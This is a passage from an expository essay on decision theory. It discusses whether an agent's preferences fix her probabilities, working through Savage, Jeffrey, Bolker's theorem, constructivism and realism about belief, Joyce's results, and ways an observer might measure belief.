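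Repairing Savage's theory by describing consequences more finely brings back the incoherent acts. "Wine as a consolation for rejection" and "wine to celebrate acceptance" would become separate consequences, each with a fixed utility. But Bradley points out that Savage also needs every consequence to be possible in every state, and nobody can receive a consolation for rejection when the journal has accepted the paper.

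Bradley thinks that Ramsey's theory is better off than Savage's, because only the coin has to be neutral and an outcome can include the circumstances in which it comes about. Baccelli holds that state-dependence affects both theories. Ramsey's agent, however, can also compare "wine after rejection" directly with "wine after acceptance", and these comparisons rule out reweightings that would reverse them. But using them to measure utility requires her to rank gambles in which a coin decides the journal's verdict. Ramsey's theory thus seems to avoid state-dependence only by relying more heavily on the gambles Jeffrey objected to.

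Drèze and Karni have explored another way to obtain unique probabilities, which uses situations where agents believe they can influence events. Eve can improve her chances by revising the paper, and how hard she works is further evidence of what acceptance is worth to her. Baccelli argues that this doesn't make the probabilities unique in general, because effort has its own disutility, and some combinations of influence and disutility lead to exactly the choices that Savage's theory describes.

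### Optimists and pessimists

Savage's probabilities can fail to be unique even when utility does not depend on the state. In *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility*, Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2016) describe a man who considers gambles on whether it will rain more in northern or in southern Ghana. If he would get 100 dollars either way, he gives the north a probability of 0.5. If the prize for the north rises to 1,000 dollars, he lowers that probability to 0.4, and at 10,000 dollars to 0.2. He explains that luck is never on his side. His choices may satisfy all of Savage's postulates, even though changing his probabilities in this way looks irrational.

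The construction is simple when there are two states. Take an ordinary agent whose expected utility for some gamble is v, and whose utilities for its two outcomes are u₁ and u₂. Then choose any increasing function f. The alternative agent has utilities f(u₁) and f(u₂), and gives the first state the probability

[f(v) − f(u₂)] / [f(u₁) − f(u₂)].

This agent's expected utility for the gamble is f(v), and since f is increasing, the two agents rank all gambles in the same order. Let f be squaring, and suppose the ordinary agent thinks the states are equally likely. For a gamble with utilities 3 and 1, v is 2, and the alternative agent gives the better outcome a probability of (4 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 3/8. If the better outcome improves from 3 to 5, v rises to 3 and the probability falls to (9 − 1)/(25 − 1) = 1/3. A function that curves the other way, such as the square root, makes the alternative agent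 an optimist.

Samet and Schmeidler's optimists and pessimists, from the previous section, each apply a single probability function to all propositions. Here the probabilities change with the stakes. Dillenberger and colleagues note that multiplying and dividing by fixed weights for each state cannot produce this effect.

Outside evidence can distinguish a pessimist from an ordinary agent. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg predicted that most people would rather bet on the first urn. Dillenberger and colleagues can interpret this preference as pessimism about the second urn, but only if prizes have the same utility whichever urn they come from. Savage's probabilities similarly depend on the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state.

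### Comparing the two kinds of freedom

A fractional linear transformation with a = 1 and V(T) = 0 reweights worlds in the same way, with k = 1 + cu. Why can k be anything in Savage's theory, when it must have this form in Jeffrey's?

Savage evaluates every act over the same full set of states. However we choose k, the new weights add up to 1 for all acts alike, so only the sum of the products matters, and k cancels from each of them. Jeffrey evaluates a proposition only over the worlds in which it is true:

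V(A) = Σ p(w)·u(w) / Σ p(w),

where both sums run over the worlds in A. Multiplying and dividing by k leaves the numerator unchanged, but the denominator becomes Σ p(w)k(w), which differs from one proposition to another. By Bolker's theorem, the ranking survives only if the new denominator is cQ(A) + dP(A) for every proposition A. The weight of each world must then be k(w) = cu(w) + d, so two equally good worlds must have the same weight, and the weight must rise or fall in a straight line as utility rises.

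In the running example, suppose we multiply the probability of Neutral by 3/2 and those of Good and Bad by 1/2, and divide each utility by the same factor. The probabilities become 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and the utilities 2, 0 and −2. No preference among Savage's acts changes. But the factors 1/2, 3/2 and 1/2 are not a linear function of the original utilities 1, 0 and −1, so some preferences between propositions must change. "Good or Neutral" and "Good or half-Bad" both had desirability 1/3. Their desirabilities are now 2/7 and 2/3, so an agent who was indifferent between them would now prefer the second.

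If the agent thinks all n states are possible and we allow state-dependent utility, preferences among Savage's acts leave n − 1 of the weights free. Jeffrey's ranking leaves only c free, however many kinds of world there are. So although Jeffrey's theory is known for indeterminate probabilities, it determines them much more closely than Savage's does without its assumption about utility. This is because Savage's agent never compares one state with another. Every act covers both acceptance and rejection, so Eve's choices between acts can't show that she would rather the journal accepted her paper. In Jeffrey's theory, that is one of her basic preferences.

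The comparison is more favourable to Savage when it comes to desire. Baccelli points out that multiplying and dividing by k rescales all the utilities in a state by the same factor. The ratios between utility differences within a state therefore stay fixed, and so does the standard measure of an agent's risk aversion (at least in states that she thinks possible). A fractional linear transformation preserves neither unless c is zero.

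### Risk-neutral probabilities

The risk-neutral probabilities of finance also come from weights that vary from state to state. Suppose an investor thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely, but an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her in the slump because she would have less money. She will pay up to three times as much for a promise of one dollar in the slump as for a promise of one dollar in the boom. An analyst can describe her as someone who values every dollar equally but gives the slump a probability of 3/4 and the boom 1/4. The weights k are then 3/2 for the slump and 1/2 for the boom. These weights hold only for small trades, because a large trade would change how much money she has in each state, and therefore how much an extra dollar is worth to her.

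Risk-neutral weights depend on how much another dollar would add to utility, whereas the weights in a fractional linear transformation depend on the level of utility. The two can differ even when both lead to a description in which every dollar counts equally. For the earlier agent, whose utility for M dollars is M/(1 + M), the fractional linear weights that turn this utility into M are proportional to 1/(1 + M). The risk-neutral weights are proportional to the value of an extra dollar, 1/(1 + M)², which falls faster as M grows.

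Suppose this agent thinks she is equally likely to have 1 dollar or 3 dollars. The proposition that she has one or the other has a desirability of (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 0.625, so she prefers it to the proposition that she has 1.50 dollars, whose desirability is 0.6. The fractional linear weights for 1 and 3 dollars are in the ratio 2 to 1, so "1 or 3" averages about 1.67 dollars and still ranks above 1.50. The risk-neutral weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so it averages 1.40 dollars and the preference reverses.

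## Whether belief and desire can be separated

Risk-neutral probabilities are a convenience for the analyst, and nobody supposes that the investor herself expects a slump. A probability function that fits all of an agent's preferences between propositions is harder to dismiss. In the running example, one representation makes Good and Bad equally likely, and the representation with c = 1/2 makes Good three times as likely as Bad, but both give the agent the same preference ranking. This raises the question of whether there is a fact about which of these she believes.

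The following argument concludes that there is not.

1. An agent's degrees of belief are whatever probabilities represent her preferences.
2. Rational preferences allow many such probabilities.
3. Nothing else about the agent selects one of them.
4. Therefore, where these probabilities differ, there is no fact about what she believes.

Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls people who accept the opening premise constructivists. They treat preferences as fundamental and probabilities as a way of describing the pattern in those preferences. Realists hold that degrees of belief are psychological states in their own right and help cause preferences.

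Bolker's theorem shows that many probability functions fit the same preferences, provided that desirability is bounded above or below. A critic could narrow the choice by adding preferences between Savage's or Ramsey's gambles, but using those gambles requires doubtful assumptions. The main disagreement is about constructivism and whether anything besides preferences could select a probability function.

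### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The theorem proves that preferences between propositions do not reveal a unique belief, but it does not prove that there is no unique belief to reveal. Suppose a receipt shows only a total of 12 pounds. We can't tell whether the customer bought three items at 4 pounds or four items at 3 pounds, but she did buy some definite number. Similarly, if preferences are the effects of beliefs and desires, different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same preferences. The conclusion that there is no unique belief follows from the theorem only if we add constructivism. The theorem is about measuring beliefs and desires, a problem that Bradley complains decision theorists have seldom separated from the problem of justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like.

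Constructivism, even if true, doesn't imply the stronger claim that belief and desire are the same kind of thing. In special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time, and neither is wrong. Their measurements mix time and distance in different proportions, but clocks and rulers still measure different things. Similarly, every representation of a ranking contains a probability, which is always positive, and a total value, which can be negative. Which measures fill these roles depends on the representation, but the roles remain distinct.

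### Is a prior part of preference?

Nesov took the strongest position, in the 2009 post that mixed probability with total value. Nesov concluded that an agent's prior, the probability function she starts with before taking in any evidence, is as much a part of her preferences as utility is, and that nothing about P is inherently a matter of knowledge. Choosing a prior would then be part of working out what one values, and since human values are complicated, there would be no simple way to do it.

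Nesov's two reasons are that we can mix P and Q without changing any preference, and that we can't choose a prior arbitrarily and then find utilities that produce a given ranking. Both are correct, but a realist can explain them equally well. If an agent's ranking doesn't fit equal probabilities for three propositions, the reason may be that she doesn't think them equally likely.

It is also doubtful that complicated values imply a complicated prior, as one reader of the post objected. If the spinner's positions are all equally likely, the agent's utility can vary with position as irregularly as you like, within some limits, and still give a valid ranking. The uniform distribution is among the probabilities that fit that ranking.

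Nesov later restricted the claim that probability and utility are on an equal footing to cases where we start with a complete procedure for making decisions. If we start only with a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, Nesov wrote, probability would be "much more of its own thing". This concedes a good deal, because people forming opinions are usually in the second position. They ask what is likely and use the answer to decide what to prefer, rather than starting with a ranking of all propositions and extracting beliefs from it.

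Demski more cautiously took the picture of rotating arrows to suggest that probability and utility are intertwined and have no meaning in isolation. Demski also thought the picture made it "somewhat more natural" to think of probability as a measure of caring. In a later comment, Demski drew the more practical lesson that we can describe an agent as having expected values for propositions without first giving her a utility for every complete possible world. This seems closer to how people think, since it is fairly easy to compare two pieces of news and almost impossible to compare two complete descriptions of the world.

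The theorem supports this practical lesson and the word "intertwined", in the sense that each desirability scale allows only one probability function. But "no meaning in isolation" is too strong even for a constructivist. In every representation of the running example, Neutral has probability 1/2 and the coin is fair, whatever desirability scale we use.

### Probability as a measure of caring

The idea of a measure of caring has a separate origin. In the 2009 post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers what the weights an agent gives to possible worlds might mean. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is, if some are more real than others, or how much the agent cares about what happens in each one.

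Wei Dai worries that the weights are arbitrary under all four readings. Before an agent has observed anything, her weights should reflect total ignorance, but any set of weights contains information. One well-known proposal gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an agent who knows nothing has no reason to choose one language over another. Wei Dai leans towards the caring interpretation because we tolerate arbitrariness more readily in values than in beliefs.

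This argument does not use Bolker's theorem, which does little to support it. An agent with a different programming language would have started with a different prior, and the two priors could differ in infinitely many ways. Under the theorem, a change to the prior preserves preferences only if it is in one direction, in proportion to how good or bad each world is. Almost any change of language would therefore change some preferences, whether we call the weights belief or caring.

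A commenter on the post asked why, if no world is privileged, we shouldn't adopt a prior on which everything turns out as we wish. Wei Dai replied that people do not care only about the worlds where they get what they want. Someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would be unlikely to spend all her money on lottery tickets.

The theorem makes this reply more precise by showing that wishful thinking either changes an agent's preferences or makes no practical difference. Suppose she is indifferent between "Good or Bad" and Neutral. If she makes Good more probable and Bad less probable without changing their desirabilities, she will now prefer "Good or Bad" to Neutral, which may be a change for the worse by her old preferences. If she also adjusts the desirabilities to compensate, her preferences stay the same and she has only described herself differently.

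Another reason for the commenter's doubt was that people have tried wishing for things and it hasn't worked. This looks like evidence about which world they are in, but it is hard to see how it could be evidence about which worlds they care about.

More recently, David Matolcsi continued this line of thought in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Matolcsi defines a probability as the odds at which you would be willing to bet on either side, and suspects that there is nothing more to probability than bets. On this view, anticipating an event means betting some of your time on thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means losing such a bet.

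But the odds also depend on what the stakes are worth, as they did with Eve's wine. Ten dollars if there is hyperinflation may be worth less than one dollar otherwise, so your willingness to bet on hyperinflation understates how likely you think it is. Matolcsi tries replacing money with a piece of chocolate and applies this to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she can choose between a bet that wins her chocolate if the coin landed heads and one that wins her chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p.

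If eating two identical chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when p = 1/3. If eating two is no better than eating one, she is indifferent when p is about 0.382. She is equally likely to have one or two chances of chocolate from the random number, so this value solves p/2 + [1 − (1 − p)²]/2 = 1/2. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on the value of forgotten experiences.

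Matolcsi's best candidate for a stake is a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. This works for rain and inflation, but not for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would be inside the simulation. Matolcsi concludes that probability is a useful concept for everyday questions, but that for some exotic ones we should give it up and ask what decision we have to make instead.

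These examples are further cases of state-dependent utility. Bolker's theorem describes a different problem, which also arises for everyday questions. If an agent finds rain good or bad news, her ranking of propositions does not fix a probability for rain, and changing the stake cannot help because the ranking contains no bets. The examples are more naturally read as showing that betting odds are an imperfect measure of belief, which is why we can say that the odds on hyperinflation are misleading. They do not show that desire is an ingredient of belief.

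### Joyce's Result 1

Joyce has done more than any other philosopher to defend Jeffrey's theory while rejecting constructivism. He gives the agent two rankings of propositions, a preference ranking by how welcome they are and a confidence ranking by how confident she is that they are true. Jeffrey's theory then divides into three requirements.

- **Axiology.** Some probability and desirability, related by Jeffrey's rule, represent her preferences.
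- **Epistemology.** Some probability function represents her confidence ranking.
- **Coherence.** If X is more probable than Y in every representation of her preferences, she is more confident of X than of Y.

Coherence thus requires her confidence ranking to include every comparison in her manifest confidence ranking. Ramsey, Savage and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti hoped to justify the laws of probability by deriving them from rules for rational preference. In Joyce's terms, this would mean deriving Epistemology from Axiology and Coherence.

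The derivation fails whenever preferences are bounded (Result 1). An agent with bounded preferences can satisfy Axiology and Coherence even though no probability function represents her confidence ranking.

The running example shows how this can happen. The manifest ranking leaves open the order of Good and Bad, and also the order of their negations. The agent can therefore be more confident of Good than of Bad, and also more confident of "not Good" than of "not Bad", without contradicting any of her preferences. These beliefs break the laws of probability, because if P(Good) is greater than P(Bad), then 1 − P(Good) must be less than 1 − P(Bad).

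Joyce concludes that the laws of probability are an independent requirement on belief. A constructivist will deny that the agent could have the incoherent beliefs in the example. On this view, a rational agent is more confident of one proposition than another only if her preferences force her to be, a principle Joyce calls Manifestation. Under this principle, the agent in the example has no opinion about whether Good or Bad is more likely, so she no longer has incoherent beliefs.

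Joyce regards Manifestation as a leftover from behaviourism, the view that psychology should deal only with what we can observe. Joyce also has an objection that doesn't depend on rejecting behaviourism. Manifestation implies that a person with bounded preferences can't form views about how likely the best things are compared with the worst, but could if the extremes mattered more to her. Joyce finds it absurd that the strength of her desires should limit what she can believe, and reports that Jeffrey credits Isaac Levi with making this point first.

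The slivers from an earlier example show how odd this consequence is. Without them, the agent's preferences leave open whether Good is more probable than half-Bad, so Manifestation forbids her to be more confident of Good. Adding one wonderful and one terrible sliver, each with a probability of only 1/1000, keeps the probability of Good above 0.2475 and that of half-Bad below 0.1263, so coherence now requires her to be more confident of Good. She has acquired this opinion because of her feelings about two remote possibilities unrelated to Good or half-Bad.

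(It is not enough for her to feel everything more strongly. If all her desirabilities doubled, the range of c would halve, but the range of each probability would stay the same. The extremes have to grow relative to the rest.)

A constructivist could answer that a richer pattern of preferences supports a more exact description of the agent without giving her a new capacity for belief. This answer is consistent, but it still means that her opinion on one subject can become definite because of how she feels about another.

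### The Buddhist without desires

Joyce's other example is a Buddhist who has extinguished all her desires. She can still regard some things as evidence for others and think some events unlikely.

This case is worse for the constructivist than the case of bounded desires. The Buddhist is indifferent between all propositions, so Bolker's uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to her. If every desirability is zero, any probability function fits her ranking, provided it gives a positive probability to every proposition in it. On the constructivist's view, she would therefore have hardly any opinions. She could be more confident of "rain or snow" than of rain, because "rain or snow" is true whenever "rain" is, but she couldn't be more confident of rain than of a plague of frogs.

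Suppose the agent in the running example gradually cares less about everything, so that all her desirabilities shrink in the same proportion. Her ranking doesn't change, and however weak her desires become, every representation gives the first toss a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. When she no longer desires anything, the ranking becomes completely flat and fits any bias in the coin. A constructivist has to say that her belief in the coin's fairness disappears at that moment, although she hasn't learned or forgotten anything.

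The constructivist could reasonably appeal instead to what the Buddhist would prefer if she had some desires, but this undermines the argument against separation. Suppose that with one set of desires she would rank propositions as in the running example, where Neutral has a probability of 1/2 in every representation. Suppose that with another set she would want Neutral to be true and dislike Good and Bad equally, so that Good, Neutral and Bad have desirabilities of −1, 1 and −1. Good and Bad would then be equally probable in every representation of her second ranking. The only probabilities for Good, Neutral and Bad that fit both rankings are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

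We can therefore identify a unique belief from two sets of desires when one set isn't enough. But we have to assume that the agent's beliefs would stay the same while her desires changed, and someone who thinks belief and desire are inseparable can't assume this.

### Belief as a primitive

If degrees of belief are not whatever represents an agent's preferences, they need not be defined in other terms at all. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that a theory of rational belief and decision should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, because several other accounts of it fail. De Finetti reduced degrees of belief to betting behaviour, and Jeffrey used such behaviour to measure them. Ramsey, David Lewis and Patrick Maher analysed them in terms of preferences and their part in decisions more generally.

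Primitivists can reject the argument's opening premise. But constructivism explains where numbers such as 1/4 come from, and primitivists need some other explanation. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is 'Real' in Probabilism?*, proposes that only comparative beliefs, such as being more confident of rain than of snow, are primitive and psychologically real, while numerical degrees of belief are not. This assumes less, and it provides exactly what Joyce's confidence ranking requires.

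In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg also reject the opening premise. They argue that we can't use theorems like Bolker's to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to justify the rule that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

An example from Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, supports them. Take an agent whose preferences between acts maximise expected utility, with probability p and utility u. Now define another belief function,

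b(E) = 9p(E) + 1,

which runs from 1 for impossible events to 10 for certain ones. It breaks the laws of probability, since heads and tails each get 5.5 but "heads or tails" gets 10 instead of 11. Yet we can obtain the same preferences from b if we change the rule for valuing acts. Instead of adding up p·u over the possible events, we add up b·u − u, and

Σ [(9p + 1)u − u] = 9 Σ p·u.

A bet worth 2 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected utility of 1. On the new rule, its value is 5.5 × 2 − 2 = 9. The rule makes every act's value nine times as large, so the ranking of acts stays the same. If fitting an agent's preferences were enough to make a function her degrees of belief, b would qualify as much as p. The constructivist needs a further reason to say that the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability.

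Elliott argues that Zynda's example does not help the argument against separation, even though it adds to the belief functions that fit an agent's preferences, because p and b are two ways of writing down the same beliefs. Similarly, we could measure lengths on a scale where putting two rods end to end multiplies their numbers instead of adding them, and the rods would be no different. We would only have to rewrite the laws of physics to suit the new scale, as Zynda rewrites the rule for valuing acts.

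*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a test for telling a new notation from a new psychological hypothesis. Part of the test is that a single rule must convert each old number into the new one, whatever proposition it belongs to. Zynda's function meets this requirement because it turns every probability of 1/4 into 3.25. A representation with state-dependent utility fails it because the new utility depends on the state as well as on the old utility.

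Elliott applies the test to rivals of expected utility theory in Savage's framework and does not discuss Jeffrey's theory, but the test can also be applied to admissible transformations. With c = 1/2, the transformation changes the probability of Good from 1/4 to 3/8 and that of Bad from 1/4 to 1/8. No function of the old probability alone could give both results. A realist who accepts Elliott's test should therefore say that representations with different values of c attribute different beliefs to the agent, even though they attribute the same preferences to her.

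### What else could select a probability?

Joyce also proves a positive theorem, Result 2, which puts requirements on confidence as well as preference. Suppose an agent's confidence ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms: she can compare any two propositions for likelihood, her comparisons are transitive, she is more confident of T than of the impossible proposition, and joining the same proposition to both sides of a comparison never changes it, as long as the added proposition is incompatible with both. In 1964, Cesáreo Villegas proved that if the ranking is also continuous and atomless, exactly one probability function represents it.

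Result 2 combines such a confidence ranking with a preference ranking that satisfies Bolker's axioms. The main condition linking the two rankings is a stronger form of impartiality. Suppose X is at least as welcome as Y, and Z is better than both. If joining X to Z lowers Z's desirability more than joining Y to Z does, then the agent must be at least as confident of X as of Y. A matching condition applies when Z is worse than both. Under these conditions, exactly one probability function represents her confidence and also belongs to a representation of her preferences.

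A single comparison is enough to fix c. In every representation of the running example, the eight possible results of three coin tosses are equally likely. Suppose the agent is exactly as confident of Good as she is that the tosses will give one of three particular results out of the eight. Then Good has a probability of 3/8, and Joyce's formula gives

c = [P'(Good) − P(Good)] / [P(Good)·V(Good)] = (3/8 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 1/2.

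Joyce therefore thinks the indeterminacy arises because people have expected a theory of preference to serve as a theory of belief, and he does not consider it a defect in Jeffrey's account of preference.

This answer won't persuade a constructivist, who doesn't accept that the agent has a confidence ranking apart from her preferences. A more promising reply starts from the fact that beliefs, unlike desires, should respond to evidence. If Eve learns that the journal accepts few papers, she ought to become less confident that it will accept hers, however much she wants it to.

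Changing in response to evidence doesn't by itself identify a measure as belief because, as Nesov noted, we can update total value by the same rule as probability. But evidence can also support a particular number. Suppose Eve is certain that the journal accepts one paper in four and rejects the rest without asking for revisions, and she has no information that sets her paper apart. A reasonable person in her position would give acceptance a probability of 1/4.

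Since Eve cares only about acceptance and rejection, her ranking fits any probability of acceptance between 0 and 1. She is certain of the same things in every representation, including that the journal accepts one paper in four, because an admissible transformation never gives a positive probability to anything that had probability 0. In one representation she gives acceptance a probability of 1/4, and in another she gives it 3/4. If rational people with no other evidence match their beliefs to known frequencies, only the first of these two representations describes a rational person.

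The reply gives us a reason to reject constructivism without simply assuming that it is false. It does assume that there is a state of belief for the rule about frequencies to govern. But a constructivist can't restate the rule here as a requirement on preferences, because Eve's preferences are the same whether we credit her with 1/4 or 3/4. A constructivist would have to give up the rule for all propositions that are good or bad news. That seems hard to accept, because the rule is much more plausible than any general theory of what beliefs are.

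However, the rule concerns what Eve ought to believe, and she might be an optimist who ignores the figures. If we always chose the representation that makes her reasonable, we could never discover her optimism. The rule also may not select any number when there is little or no evidence, as with a prior before any observation. This is the situation that troubled Wei Dai.

### Jeffrey's attitude

Jeffrey did not think that rational people must have unique probabilities. Joyce, citing Jeffrey's 1983 essay "Bayesianism with a Human Face", calls him a "modest" Bayesian, Mark Kaplan's term. On this view, a person may have no opinion about whether one proposition is more likely than another. Rationality requires only that she could fill such gaps so that some probability function would represent the resulting comparisons of confidence.

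Joyce thinks Jeffrey's position was different in the first edition of *The Logic of Decision*, whose axioms all concern preference. In Joyce's view, Jeffrey then also hoped to base the laws of probability on preference alone, although his theory was unsuited to this.

If people can lack exact degrees of belief, as Jeffrey allowed, it is less alarming that probabilities are not unique, but this doesn't support the argument against separating belief from desire. A person may have no exact opinion about a proposition that is neither good nor bad news, even though Bolker's theorem allows no variation in the probability of such a proposition. Conversely, a person can have exact opinions about everything, and an observer who knows only her ranking of propositions will still find many probability functions that fit it.

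## What an observer can learn from an agent's choices

Suppose an observer knows the agent's whole ranking in the running example, down to the finest propositions, and nothing else about her. He can predict which of any two pieces of news she would rather hear, and he knows everything on which the representations agree. But he can't tell whether she thinks Good more likely than Bad, or whether Bad would be worse for her than Good would be good. If he learned her odds of Good against Bad, he could work out how the two compare in desirability, and vice versa.

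### Most propositions are not options

Someone who sees only the agent's choices learns far less than someone who knows its full preference ranking, because most propositions are not acts. No one can choose between Good and Bad, or between "N1 or Good" and "N2 or Good", the comparison that showed which piece of Neutral was more probable. Demski's traveller can choose a path but not a world. When she goes left, the observer learns only that V(Left) is greater than V(Right), which is one inequality in a ranking of infinitely many propositions.

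Even this inference assumes that she chooses the act she would most like to learn she will perform. In Broome's example of the twins, a person who reasons causally will act nasty, although she would rather learn that she is going to act nice. An observer who inferred her ranking from her choice would put these two propositions in the wrong order.

An observer can't use bets to measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts, because a bet on an act changes what the act is worth to her. Rabinowicz reconstructs an argument to this effect by Wolfgang Spohn in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Suppose going left is worth 5 to her and going right is worth 8, and bets pay in the same units. She would buy a bet on her going left that costs 96 and pays 100, because buying it and going left gives her 5 + 4 = 9, which is more than 8. Buying at that price would normally indicate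 a probability of at least 0.96. But she would refuse a bet that costs 1 and pays 3, since 5 + 2 is only 7, which would normally indicate a probability of at most 1/3. Both decisions depend on the bet's net gain rather than its odds.

Spohn and Isaac Levi conclude that a person who is deliberating has no probabilities for her options. Rabinowicz is not persuaded, partly because probabilities may be less tightly connected to betting than the argument requires. If Spohn and Levi are right, Bolker's axioms are too strong, because they imply that the agent has a probability for every proposition in her ranking, including her acts. Rabinowicz notes that the axioms would have to be weakened considerably to allow for missing probabilities.

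An observer who wants anything like the agent's full ranking therefore has to ask her for it. If he believes what she says about which news she would prefer, he has no obvious reason to doubt what she says about how likely things are.

### Watching the agent learn

Beliefs change when new information arrives, so one might expect an agent's reactions to news to give away what she believed. They don't, if she learns in the standard way. When she learns that E is true and nothing more, her new probability for A is P(A and E)/P(E), and its new desirability is V(A and E). (Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, also subtracts V(E) and adds V(T), which only moves the zero.)

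In one of Bradley's examples, you would rather take white wine than red to a dinner party if your hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. You phone them, learn that it will be fish, and now prefer white. An observer who knew your whole ranking could have predicted this, because you already ranked "white wine and fish" above "red wine and fish". In general, after learning E, an agent ranks A above B exactly when she previously ranked "A and E" above "B and E". All representations give the same old ranking, so they also give the same new one.

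The algebra confirms this. The transformed agent's new probability for A is

P'(A and E)/P'(E) = [P(A and E)/P(E)] · [cV(A and E) + d]/[cV(E) + d].

The first factor on the right is the original agent's new probability for A, and V(A and E) is her new desirability for it. Since cV(E) + d is the same for every A, a fractional linear transformation also relates the two new pairs. Its constants are the original four, each divided by cV(E) + d.

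Suppose the agent in the running example learns that Bad is false. The probability of Good rises from 1/4 to 1/3 in the original representation, and from 3/8 to 3/7 in the one with c = 1/2. The observer still can't tell which representation is right. If he knows only her new ranking, he can infer even less than before, because with only two kinds of outcome left, that ranking fits any probability of Good between 0 and 1. If he also remembers her old ranking, he can at least tell that the probability is below 1/2.

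### Uncertain evidence

Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence applies when an experience changes the probabilities of a set of incompatible alternatives, or cells, that cover all the possibilities, but doesn't change the proportions between probabilities within each cell. If P gives the old probabilities and q(E) is the new probability of cell E, the new probability of A is the sum of q(E)·P(A and E)/P(E) over all the cells.

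Jeffrey discussed changes of preference in a seven-page paper, *A note on the kinematics of preference* (Jeffrey 1977). Bradley, who develops the subject at greater length, remarks that Jeffrey gave it little direct attention. Bradley's main condition is that the agent keeps the same preferences supposing a given cell is true. For simplicity, he assumes unbounded preferences, which make the probabilities unique, but we can also ask what happens when c is free.

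Let r(E) = q(E)/P(E) be the factor by which the experience multiplies the probability of cell E. If the desirabilities of the finest possibilities don't change, A's new probability is the sum of r(E)·P(A and E), and its new total value is the sum of r(E)·Q(A and E). Now let the transformed agent apply the same factors to her own probabilities. She gets

Σ r(E)·P'(A and E) = Σ r(E)·[cQ(A and E) + dP(A and E)],

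which is c times the original agent's new total value plus d times her new probability. If we divide by a constant so that T has probability 1 again, the result is another admissible transformation, and the two agents still have the same preferences. The transformed agent's new weight on each cell is proportional to

q(E)·[cV(E) + d].

For example, suppose an encouraging rumour changes the original agent's probabilities for Good, Neutral and Bad to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

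| Cell | P before | P after | P' before, c = 1/2 | P' after, c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| Bad | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/9 |

In the original representation, "Good or Bad" now has a desirability of 1/3 and T has 1/4. In the other representation, the values are 2/7 and 2/9, so both agents now prefer "Good or Bad" to the status quo.

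The two agents finish with different probabilities, but the rumour has doubled each agent's odds of Good against Bad, so it seems reasonable to say that they responded to it in the same way. In the preface to *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (Jeffrey 1992), Jeffrey suggests that we may record data as factors by which to multiply probabilities or odds, instead of as new probabilities.

Since the cells can be as fine as we like, the calculation covers almost any change of belief that leaves the agent's desires unchanged. A change of desire would be more useful to the observer, as it was with the Buddhist, but only if he knew that the agent's beliefs had stayed the same.

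### Asking how confident she is

Joyce solved this by adding a complete ranking of propositions by confidence, although one exact match in confidence between Good and some result of the coin tosses is enough to fix c. An observer who already knows the agent's preferences can approximate c by asking yes-or-no questions about the agent's confidence. For example, if the agent is more confident in Good than in two heads on the first two tosses, c is positive. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers can narrow c from an interval of width 2 to one of about 0.002.

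The observer can then ask her about Bad as a check. If c is 1/2, she should be exactly as confident of Bad as of one particular result of three tosses. If she says she isn't, either her reports are inaccurate or her beliefs and preferences do not fit together as the theory requires. The drawback of the method is that the observer must trust her reports and assume her opinions are this precise.

In Elliott's classification, this is an epistemic way of measuring belief, because it relies on relations between beliefs, while Ramsey's method is decision-theoretic. Elliott's draft paper *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* shows that the first kind of evidence can be insufficient without the second. Take three states, and consider three agents who assign them these probabilities:

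| Agent | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Third | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/10 |

All three agents rank events in the same order of likelihood. An observer who knows how they compare conditional confidence, such as whether they are more confident of one event given a second than of a third given a fourth, can distinguish the first agent from the other two but not the second from the third. Their preferences between gambles distinguish all three. The first agent would need three units of utility in state 3 to give up one unit in state 1, the second would need four, and the third would need five.

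In a version of Savage's theory with finitely many states and consequences, Elliott proves that if preference and confidence together meet eight conditions, exactly one probability function fits both. Elliott concludes that "three times as confident" can get its meaning partly from the role confidence plays in decisions. Similarly, we explain what "three times as dense" means by referring to mass and volume.

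In Bolker's theory, the endless coin tosses provide enough comparisons to make the exchange rates unnecessary. Elliott's example is more relevant to real people, who compare only a limited number of things. But the exchange rates depend on the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose every prize were worth a third more to the second agent in state 3 and a ninth less in state 2. She would then make the same choices as the first agent and have the same confidence ranking. So an observer who knows an agent's confidence ranking as well as her preferences still needs an assumption about utility.

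### Preferences between conditionals

Another possibility is to ask the agent about conditionals, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, extends Jeffrey's ranking to include them and proves that the extended ranking determines a unique probability. With V(T) = 0, his rule for a conditional is

V(if F, then G) = P(F)·[V(F and G) − V(F)].

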